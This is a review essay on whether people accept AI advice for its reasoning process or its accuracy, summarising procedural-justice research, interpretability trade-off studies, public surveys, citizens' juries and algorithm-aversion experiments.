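# Process Legitimacy and Outcome Accuracy in the Acceptance of AI Advice

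## Two reasons to accept advice from a machine

AI advisors make recommendations about diagnoses, bail, loans and investments, and people then decide what to do. A person can accept this advice because the advisor reached it in a way that seems proper, or because the advisor has a record of being right. Process legitimacy is how proper people consider the process behind a decision or piece of advice. Outcome accuracy is how often the advice proves right when checked against what happened or against a trusted answer. Psychologists, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists have studied how people weigh the two, and companies that train AI models face a similar choice when they decide what to reward.

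Suppose a hospital has to make 1,000 decisions, each for a different patient, and can choose between two advisors. The first is right 80% of the time and gives reasons that a specialist would recognise. The second is right 90% of the time and gives no reasons. If the staff always follow the advice, they make 200 errors with the first advisor and 100 with the second, a net difference of 100. If the advisors err independently, both are wrong in 20 cases, only the first is wrong in 180, and only the second is wrong in 80, so choosing the first hurts 180 patients and spares 80 others.

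Reasons could make up for the first advisor's extra errors, most obviously by helping doctors catch mistakes. A doctor can check reasons against the patient, but can do much less with a bare verdict. Suppose doctors overrule the first advisor when its reasoning looks wrong, and find the right answer whenever they overrule bad advice. If they catch half of the 200 errors and never overrule good advice, the two advisors lead to the same number of errors. But people who read reasons also reject some good advice. If the doctors overrule 5% of the 800 correct recommendations, they add 40 errors and must catch 70% of the bad recommendations to break even.

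An advisor's reasons have benefits that its error rate doesn't measure. They let the user add what the advisor left out. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not know that. An advisor's track record is also a guide only to cases like the ones it is based on. Rudin recounts how a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not the illness. A system like that can be right 90% of the time in one hospital and do much worse in the next. Some people also want reasons for their own sake, or because they will have to justify the decision to somebody else.

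Reliance means acting on advice, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Overreliance means acting on advice that is wrong. A doctor who always follows the first advisor follows wrong advice 200 times, compared with 100 times for the second. If the first advisor is a human colleague and the second a program, choosing the colleague looks like algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that does at least as well. The term applies only if the colleague's reasons don't help the doctor catch enough of the colleague's errors to make up the difference.

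### Four meanings of "process"

A bank might refuse a loan on a model's advice. The model may weigh income against debt much as a loan officer would. This is recognisable reasoning, which follows steps and considerations that a person knows from their own or a professional's practice. The bank may send a letter naming the factors that counted most. The letter is an explanation, meaning the reasons someone gives a person for a piece of advice, whether or not those reasons produced it. The applicant may get a hearing or an appeal, which is what lawyers usually mean by fair procedure. Or a member of staff may make the final decision, so that a human is in charge.

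A bank can offer recognisable reasoning, an explanation or an appeal without offering the other two. It can use a model that reasons just like a loan officer and tell the applicant nothing. It can send a well-written letter about a model whose workings no loan officer would recognise, or let the applicant appeal to a clerk who knows no more than the applicant about how the model produced the score. So a finding that people value appeals is weak evidence that they want recognisable reasoning.

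Researchers have nonetheless long confused these meanings. According to Bobocel and Gosse (2015) in *Procedural Justice*, Bies and Moag complained in 1986 that studies of fair procedure had either neglected the way officials treat people or confused it with the rules they apply. In one experiment from those years, Bies and Shapiro described a manager's questionable conduct to MBA students and gave half of them an excuse for it. The students who read the excuse thought the manager fairer, though the conduct was the same. Researchers published much work of this kind as studies of procedural justice.

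*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of that literature, also cites research on malpractice suits. Primary care physicians who had never been sued explained more and encouraged patients to talk more than those who had been sued, but there was no such difference among surgeons. These findings are evidence about explanation and bedside manner, but we can learn little from them about hearings or appeals.

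Rudin discusses a "right to an explanation" under the European Union's data protection regulation, but the sentence she quotes from it gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", which concerns human involvement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) cites the regulation's right to explanation as one source of the demand for models whose inner workings people can understand, which goes further still. Rudin points out that the rules require only an explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

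Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning matches what produced the output. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model built to explain the first could imitate its predictions quite well with a rule based on race, but that rule would be a false explanation. A defendant who objected to it would be objecting to something the first model never did, and a user could just as easily approve of a false explanation.

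### Why people care about procedure

Much of the theory comes from research on procedural justice, which began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They distinguished decision control, which is a person's power over the result of a dispute, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. In simulated legal disputes, they found that people who kept process control thought the procedure was fairer and were more satisfied with the verdict, even when somebody else made the decision.

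Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental account of this, in which people want a say because it improves their chances of a fair result. In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed instead that people learn from a procedure where they stand in a group, and that a polite and neutral hearing is a sign of respect whatever the outcome. In support of their account, a chance to speak raises fairness ratings even among people who do not expect it to change anything. Lind and Tyler thought that people have both motives.

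The effect appears in behaviour as well as ratings. MacCoun reports a study of litigants in nine US states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their judgments of the procedure predicted acceptance more strongly (standardised coefficient .47) than the size of the award did (.20). These are correlations, and litigants who had already decided to accept may have remembered the hearing more kindly. Timing matters too. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure beforehand look for the best outcome, while people looking back on one judge it by how they were treated. A survey about AI advisors could therefore get different answers depending on whether researchers ask before or after people use one.

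The two accounts predict different reactions to a machine with an excellent record. If people want process mainly as a route to good results, proof of good results should largely replace it. If they want respect, such proof should not replace it, and it isn't obvious that a program's explanation would help either. The first prediction gets some support from a later idea, fairness heuristic theory, according to which people use a fair procedure as a stand-in for results they cannot yet see. In laboratory studies, having a say mattered less when participants learned the outcome first or knew what others had received, though it rarely stopped mattering entirely. Patients and investors usually have to act on advice before they can see whether it was right, which is when a fair procedure should matter most.

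People's idea of a fair procedure also includes accuracy. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently contributed to their judgment of whether the authorities had acted fairly, including the quality of the decisions and the opportunity to correct errors. Other factors included honesty, lack of bias and a chance to be heard. Someone who picks the 80% advisor for its process may therefore simply believe it is right more often.

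That belief can be wrong. In Thibaut and Walker's own experiments, most participants thought the adversarial format was the fairest, but it also gave the decider a more skewed selection of the facts. A procedure can even be just for show. MacCoun describes a judge whose settlement conference had produced a deal that one plaintiff might refuse because she wanted her day in court. After the judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, she agreed to the settlement.

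It is unclear how far this carries over to advice. According to *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker's 1978 theory separated conflicts about what is true from conflicts of interest. They thought an investigator with full control suits questions of truth, while letting each side argue its case suits conflicts of interest. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of truth, so even the founders of the field gave no strong reason to expect patients to need a say in answering it. Bail and loan decisions involve both kinds of conflict, and MacCoun doubts that anyone can separate the two in practice.

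### Are explainable systems less accurate?

The hospital faces a dilemma only if the advisor that gives reasons is less accurate. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs, and researchers have argued for years about whether it reduces accuracy. In this debate, a "black box" is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

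Rudin calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, where each column has a meaning such as age or income. On such data, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. They can even perform better, because people who understand a model can fix it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

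Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, with a model of three rules. The small model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar error rates. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against complex models in general, because by Rudin's own account experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning, and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. However, she adds that standard machine learning tools do no better on this task.

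Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both sides of the supposed trade-off. They trained black-box and interpretable models to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The best models of each kind were within a percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But in the housing task, they differed more in the share of the model's picks that were correct when assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. The best black box scored 0.85 and the best interpretable model 0.78, so using the interpretable model would mean about 17 more wasted visits in every 250.

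Bell and colleagues then tested understanding with 168 people from education and 168 from real estate. Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box, and tried to predict each model's output for a given student or house and name the input that mattered most to it. The interpretable models gave no significant advantage, and participants found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the input at the top as the most important, even though the instructions indicated otherwise. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their data don't fully support this for housing, because the survey didn't use the black box that scored 0.85. It used a different one that scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. The participants also had nothing at stake.

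Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a small but real gap in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Billa and colleagues ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with each other. They found that models built to be as simple as possible took longer to train.

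| Comparison | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues, students | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bell and colleagues, students | Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Bell and colleagues, houses | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bell and colleagues, houses | Precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | AUC | 0.917 | 0.900 |

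All of these gaps are smaller than the ten points in the hospital example. For credit scores, bail and other decisions from tables of data, anyone who claims to face a choice that stark should first show that they tried to build a good interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, goes further and calls the choice between an accurate robot surgeon and a less accurate human one moot once somebody builds an interpretable robot. That argument depends on somebody being able to build one. The survey cites image-recognition models that became interpretable without losing accuracy, while *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still presents a trade-off between the two as the general pattern, particularly on complex tasks. For a large language model that advises on law or medicine, nobody has a three-rule equivalent to compare it with. Such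 a model can give reasons in fluent prose, but whether they faithfully reflect how it reached its advice remains an open question.

### Rewarding the reasoning or the result

Outcome-based supervision means training or checking a model by whether its final result is good or correct. A 2022 essay by the research organisation Ought gives the example of a model that advises on business decisions. Its developers would train it on trades, product launches and hiring, and reward the choices that later brought good returns.

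Process-based supervision means training or checking a model by judging its reasoning steps or actions, without rewarding the eventual result. In Ought's process-based version of the business advisor, the model learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. The standard here is approval, a human or model judge's verdict that an answer or reasoning step looks right, so a product launch can be approved and still lose money.

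## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

The hospital in the opening example must choose between an advisor that is right more often and one that gives reasons. Researchers have put choices like this to members of the public in surveys, experiments and week-long discussions. The results vary widely, largely because the researchers asked different questions. People rate explanations as important when having them doesn't reduce accuracy. When an explanation means more errors, many people choose accuracy instead, especially in medicine. In hiring and criminal justice, most people still want at least a partial explanation.

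### Ratings and a trade-off slider

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first three, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in a range of uses, "even if it performs accurately". The scale ran from 1 (not at all important) through 3 (moderately important) to 5 (extremely important). Average ratings in representative samples were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. In the first study, participants rated explainability as most important for parole reviews (median 5) and much less important for organising photographs (median 2). Whether the AI decided by itself or only advised a human made no significant difference.

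In a fourth study, 84 participants rated versions of scenarios, such as an AI allocating vaccines, in which the stakes were high or low and supplies were scarce or plentiful. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

Nussberger and colleagues then asked 261 people to rate the importance of explainability separately for models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 at every level and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. A model that is right 60% of the time makes four times as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time, so people who wanted explanations mainly to catch errors should have cared much more about them for the weaker model. This is some evidence that people value explanations for other reasons too. But participants didn't have to give anything up to rate explainability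 highly, and they may simply have set all four sliders to about the same value.

The last two studies asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability. Participants saw a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and a "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable" AI at the other. Negative scores favoured accuracy, positive scores favoured explainability, and zero meant indifference. Participants favoured accuracy on average, scoring −0.36 in a sample of 112 people and −0.32 in a representative US sample of 1,344.

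Both averages are clearly below zero, but the preference is mild. The test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the scale must extend at least 1.4 on each side of zero. The average answer was therefore at most a quarter of the way from the middle to the accuracy end, and many answers probably favoured explainability.

High stakes moved people further towards accuracy, by 0.42 points in the smaller study and 0.28 in the larger one. Scarcity did the same, by 0.30 and 0.15. Nussberger and colleagues describe the effects in the larger study as extremely small, and scarcity no longer had a significant effect in a further experiment that didn't mention how much the supply could vary. High stakes had also raised the rated importance of explanations, which is compatible with the shift towards accuracy. When more is at risk, people want more of anything that might protect them, but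 if they can't have everything, they give priority to avoiding errors.

The answers show which way people lean, but the slider's endpoints make it hard to tell how many errors they would accept for an explanation. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is of little use however well it explains itself, so people had a reason to avoid that end whatever they thought of explanations. Real systems differ in accuracy by far less. The largest gap that Bell and colleagues found was seven percentage points. Someone who would accept two extra errors in every 100 cases in return for a full explanation had no obvious place to put the slider, because even the midpoint, taken literally, is an AI that is half accurate, which hardly anyone would want.

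The wording may also have favoured accuracy. The instructions stated that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but the definition of explainability covered only how much a person can understand, without mentioning any harm from understanding less. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the prominence of "mistakes" might have inflated the preference for accuracy.

### Choosing between stated levels of accuracy

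In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) used more realistic options. They asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to choose one of three systems on behalf of an organisation. The first was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, the second was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate and not transparent. Participants read that all three were on the market and already in use.

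Participants chose among three systems, numbered from 1 for the least accurate to 3 for the most accurate. The average choice was 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.82, which implies that about a third of participants chose each system. Roughly one in three therefore preferred full transparency even though it meant 20 more errors in every 100 cases.

Each participant chose a system for one of four fields. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for screening job applicants or scoring credit, and 1.67 times as high as for selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The regression implies that in medicine about 43% chose the system with 95% accuracy, compared with about 29% in hiring. Field, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who tend to trust automated systems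 chose accuracy more often, and people who enjoy engaging with technology chose transparency more often.

Hunsicker and colleagues also tested something close to the worry about "mistakes" by telling some participants that a system was right in 95% of cases and others that it was wrong in 5%. Those who read about errors rated their chosen system as less competent, but they weren't significantly more likely to choose accuracy. But the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of wording, and the preference Nussberger and colleagues found was also modest.

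### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met for five days each in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and then vote. This gives them much longer to think than a survey, where participants may spend a minute or two on a question they have never thought about. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The organisers also tried to match the public's views on automated decisions, and 23 of the 36 jurors started out uncomfortable with full automation.

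The jurors considered the same three kinds of system in each of four scenarios. System A was an expert system. It was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could follow its reasoning from start to finish. System B was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was as accurate as an expert, and people could know which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning and was more accurate than an expert, but gave no explanation.

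| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for A (least accurate, full explanation) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| Voted for B (expert-level, partial explanation) | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| Voted for C (most accurate, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Said an explanation was very or fairly important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |

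The medical votes were far more lopsided than any of the survey results. Even in criminal justice, the fully explained system didn't win a majority, because 21 of the 36 jurors chose one of the two more accurate systems. Most jurors said it was not very or not at all important for a patient to receive an explanation of a stroke diagnosis or a kidney match. They gave these answers after days of discussing the possible drawbacks of explanations.

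The jurors' reasons depended largely on what a person could do with an explanation. They thought a patient mainly needed a quick, correct diagnosis, and noted that doctors don't routinely explain how they diagnose a stroke. On kidney matching, one juror wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." More accurate matching would also waste fewer kidneys. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to see what to work on.

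Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much in the other two scenarios. In recruitment, they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job. In criminal justice, one juror thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective, and another doubted that AI could detect something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Jurors worried that past decisions had biased the data, and thought people could find and challenge this bias more easily in an explainable system. But some argued that human decisions are often biased and that AI could correct them.

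This resembles Thibaut and Walker's distinction between disputes about what is true and conflicts of interest. When a question had a checkable answer, the jurors were content to leave it to whichever system answered it best. They wanted reasons when they doubted that such an answer existed, or when the person concerned might want to dispute the result.

A minority of jurors had concerns about unexplained systems in medicine too. Some feared that doctors would rely on the machine too much and lose their skills, or asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. Those who voted for System B in the medical scenarios thought some explanation might help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

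The gap between medicine and the other fields may partly come from the witnesses. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the charity the Stroke Association. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. A patient on a waiting list could well make a strong case for accuracy. However, Hunsicker and colleagues found a difference in the same direction without any witnesses, so the witnesses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

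Thirty-six people are also a small sample, and people who deliberate together influence each other. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so the difference must have come from their members or their discussions.

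### When accuracy is equal

In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should learn to build AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning faithfully. They surveyed 150 people in the US to find out whether people want this kind of AI when the alternative is equally accurate.

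Participants read about three kinds of AI. "Process-Hidden AI" can't accurately describe how it reached its output. "Machine-Reasoning AI" accurately describes its reasoning, but that reasoning "can feel unfamiliar or foreign to human ways of thinking". "Human-Reasoning AI" also describes its reasoning accurately, and that reasoning is designed to "mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

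When told to assume that all three kinds of AI were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, though this is a low bar because one situation is enough. The researchers then asked about 16 specific tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail and the choice of military targets. Participants preferred Machine-Reasoning AI for software troubleshooting, investment risk and credit card fraud. They preferred Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather, though many had no preference on those two.

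These answers show which system people prefer when accuracy is equal. They don't show that a participant who prefers human-like reasoning for bail decisions would accept any more wrong decisions to get it. Keswani and colleagues accept that a large difference in accuracy could justify choosing the other system. When they asked about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most participants rated accuracy as essential. Just over a quarter rated it essential that an AI decide as they themselves would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable.

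The descriptions may also have biased the result. "Thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments, while "foreign" is not, so a reader could reasonably infer that the thoughtful system is better in some way the accuracy figure doesn't capture. Some participants probably did not treat the systems as equally accurate, either. Asked when they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, one participant mentioned situations where "accuracy has to be 100%".

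Many of the other written answers were about explanations in general. People wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer so they could learn from it or justify it to colleagues. Machine-Reasoning AI would also meet some of these needs. The comparison between the two systems that accurately explain their reasoning is therefore the best test of recognisable reasoning, but it is also where the loaded wording matters most.

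A ranking exercise by Keswani and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. It described six systems for self-driving cars and kidney allocation, which differed in how they reasoned, how easy they were to understand and whether users could modify their reasoning. Participants' top choice was an easily understood, modifiable system with human-like reasoning. An unmodifiable version of the same system came second, ahead of a modifiable and equally understandable system that reasoned differently. Participants therefore seemed to want human-like reasoning as well as clarity, and to value it more than being able to modify the system. However, "accuracy" here meant how well the AI's decisions matched the ones the participant would make with enough time and information, which is a sensible standard for a personal assistant but different from outcome accuracy.

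The survey also compared high-stakes with low-stakes situations. On a scale from 0 to 5, high stakes increased the effect of a clear explanation on trust by 0.80 points and the effect of accuracy by 0.65. They increased the effect of an AI deciding as the participant would by only 0.37, the smallest change among the survey's five qualities. People facing a serious decision seem to want correct and understandable advice more than they want advice that resembles their own thinking.

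Keswani and colleagues respond to an objection that trust in AI should depend on its performance, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but answer that in some important settings people want AI that thinks like them and may not use anything else. This is a good reason to expect slow adoption of other systems, but not to think those systems give worse advice.

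A second objection is that AI with human-like reasoning will always be less accurate. They reply, as Rudin does about interpretable models, that it need not be in principle, and that early attempts have not always lost accuracy. If they are right, their survey covers the choice developers will actually face, which is between equally accurate systems. Otherwise, the juries and the forced choices are better guides.

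Critics also say that modelling one person's reasoning would take too much data. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their decisions, because the explanations should provide more information than the decisions alone. They also respond to the claim that neural networks already think like brains, arguing that even the best networks work at a different level of abstraction from human reasoning.

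### Choices with money at stake

In all of these studies, participants lost nothing if they chose badly. But Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, paid 280 people a bonus of up to £5 for accurate forecasts of how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. Before they started, 180 of them had to decide whether to use a model's forecasts or their own. They all knew the model was off by 80 bikes on average, and some also saw charts of how it used the weather, the time of day and other factors.

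People who saw the charts were only slightly more likely to choose the model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting people adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bikes made them significantly more likely to choose it. This is roughly the opposite of Keswani and colleagues' ranking, in which people put familiar reasoning above control. However, forecasting bike rentals isn't a moral dilemma, and a sample of 180 could be too small to detect a modest effect.

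In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 participants first chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions describing their preferences. One AI agent followed the instructions, while another inferred the preferences from the participant's earlier choices alone. Participants decided which agent would choose lotteries for them in a later round that could determine their bonus.

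The agent with the instructions matched 71% of the choices that participants later made for themselves, and the agent with the past choices matched 74%. Most people picked the agent they believed was better, which suggests that they were trying to maximise accuracy. But they picked the agent that was actually better no more often than chance would predict. They had no track record to go on, and the average gap was small. Still, few advisors outside experiments come with a reliable accuracy figure, and surveys that supply one skip the step of judging which advisor is more accurate, which people find difficult.

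People may even avoid explanations when they are paid for results, as Chan (2026) found in *Preference for Explainable AI* with participants who acted as loan officers. Neither Bohlen and colleagues nor Ellis and Huang let participants trade a known amount of accuracy for an explanation, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy people would give up for one.

### Comparing the measures

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears once we ask what a participant had to give up to get an explanation.

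| Measure | Study | Cost of an explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | Nussberger and colleagues | None | At least 3.72 out of 5 at every accuracy level |
| Slider | Nussberger and colleagues | An unspecified loss of accuracy | Mild preference for accuracy |
| Choice between three systems | Hunsicker and colleagues | 10 or 20 percentage points of accuracy | About a third chose each system |
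| Vote after deliberation | van der Veer and colleagues | Better-than-expert accuracy | 86–92% chose accuracy in medicine, 22–25% elsewhere |
| Choice at equal accuracy | Keswani and colleagues | None | Majority for human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 tasks |
| Paid choice of a model | Bohlen and colleagues | None | No significant effect of showing the model's logic |

Another common method is the conjoint survey, in which people choose between imaginary systems that differ in several ways at once, and researchers calculate how much each feature affected the choices. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites such surveys in dermatology by Haggenmüller and colleagues, where explainability carried 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The weights in a conjoint survey depend on the range of options, so these results may not contradict the juries' medical votes, though they appear to.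 If every system is between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy will matter little to the choice, even for people who would never accept a system that is right 70% of the time.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* uses the same method in a survey of 3,000 Americans. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a conjoint survey in Singapore, warns that hypothetical answers may not match real choices, and that people may simplify a complicated comparison, for instance by looking at only one or two features.

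The answers a survey allows also affect its results. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, studied how 777 Americans trade off fairness, accuracy, privacy and security in automated decisions. In a pilot, people could say they had no preference. After feedback, the researchers removed that option to encourage participants to choose. Requiring a choice produces clearer results, but it makes weak preferences hard to tell from strong ones. Keswani and colleagues kept a "no preference" option, so their majorities don't include indifferent people.

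Participants may also have their own idea of accuracy. Those in Bosri and colleagues' study tended to regard unfair or manipulated decisions as inaccurate. Someone with this view who chooses an explainable system for bail decisions may not think they are sacrificing accuracy. They may expect the explanations to expose unfair decisions, and count those as errors not included in the official accuracy figure.

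For a hospital deciding which system to buy, the juries' votes are probably the most useful of these results, because the jurors knew how much accuracy would be lost in exchange for an explanation and had time to consider who would be harmed by that loss. The hospital would benefit from repeating the exercise with its own patients and a more varied set of witnesses. Paid choices are a better guide than votes to whether its doctors will follow the system's advice, though forecasting bike rentals for a £5 bonus is very different from being responsible for a patient.

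## Why people judge advice by its reasoning

People often turn down an advisor that is right more often than the alternative, even when accuracy would earn them money. Psychologists have found several causes. People quickly lose faith in a program that makes mistakes, they want some say in the result, and they feel that they understand human judgment better than a program's. This feeling is partly an illusion. But judging advice by its reasoning can also be sensible, because the reasoning can be evidence that the advice is correct, and people have other uses for the reasoning too.

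### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class, from the same facts the model used, such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first practiced on 15 students and saw the true results next to the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

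Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both their own and the model's practice forecasts saw the model do better. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people without practice and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's forecasts. People who saw only their own forecasts lost little confidence in themselves (2.70 against 2.47, not a significant difference), although their mistakes were larger than the model's.

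The task was so hard that any forecaster would have seemed inaccurate. Judging by the bonuses, the model's forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth for about 18% of students, compared with about 14% for the participants' forecasts. Someone who watched 15 practice rounds would typically have seen the model miss by more than five percentiles in 12 of them.

But the effect also appeared when the model had a much larger advantage. In two more experiments, 410 and 1,036 people estimated the rank of US states by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, though in the smaller experiment the effect wasn't significant among those who had seen the model do better. The same pattern appeared when another 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's,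 so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

High expectations are part of the reason people turn away from a model after seeing it perform. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15. They were right to expect less, and 15 was still too high. Their mistake was to choose their own forecasts over the model's, since people got only about 2 states exactly right. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, only 55% chose it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63% if they hadn't.

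People may forgive human errors more easily because of their beliefs about how humans reason. Participants thought that the model weighed information more consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In this task, however, people hardly improved. In the second experiment, 206 people practised with feedback, and their average error fell from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the paid round. The model's error was 22.6 both times.

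### Wanting some control over the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' scores on a maths test. Participants could choose to use a model's forecasts, which they all knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

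The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of two percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that misses by 17.5, so people can't have wanted the option mainly to correct the model's errors. Those with the two-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. But having the option made people more accurate, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was superior.

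Participants' preference for forecasts they could adjust fits the finding from research on procedural justice that people accept results more readily when they have had a say. It is weaker evidence that people want recognisable reasoning, because participants knew which facts the model used but not how it weighed them, and adjusting its forecasts didn't show them how. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could adjust them, so the wish for control isn't specific to machines.

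### Feeling that one understands human judgment

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) deals more directly with understanding. It compares how well people and algorithms predict what somebody will find funny. Cass Sunstein describes one of the experiments in a 2016 column in the Valley News. Researchers recruited 61 pairs of people, mostly friends or relatives, at a museum in Chicago. Everyone rated 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm built from 454 people's ratings made better predictions. The margin wasn't always large. *It's No Joke*, which quotes a Forbes article on the research, gives figures from 75 pairs, in which the algorithm was right 61% of the time and people 57%.

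People were nonetheless reluctant to rely on the algorithm. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the way humans make recommendations is easier to understand. But few people could say exactly how they know a friend will laugh at a joke, so they may be confusing familiarity with understanding.

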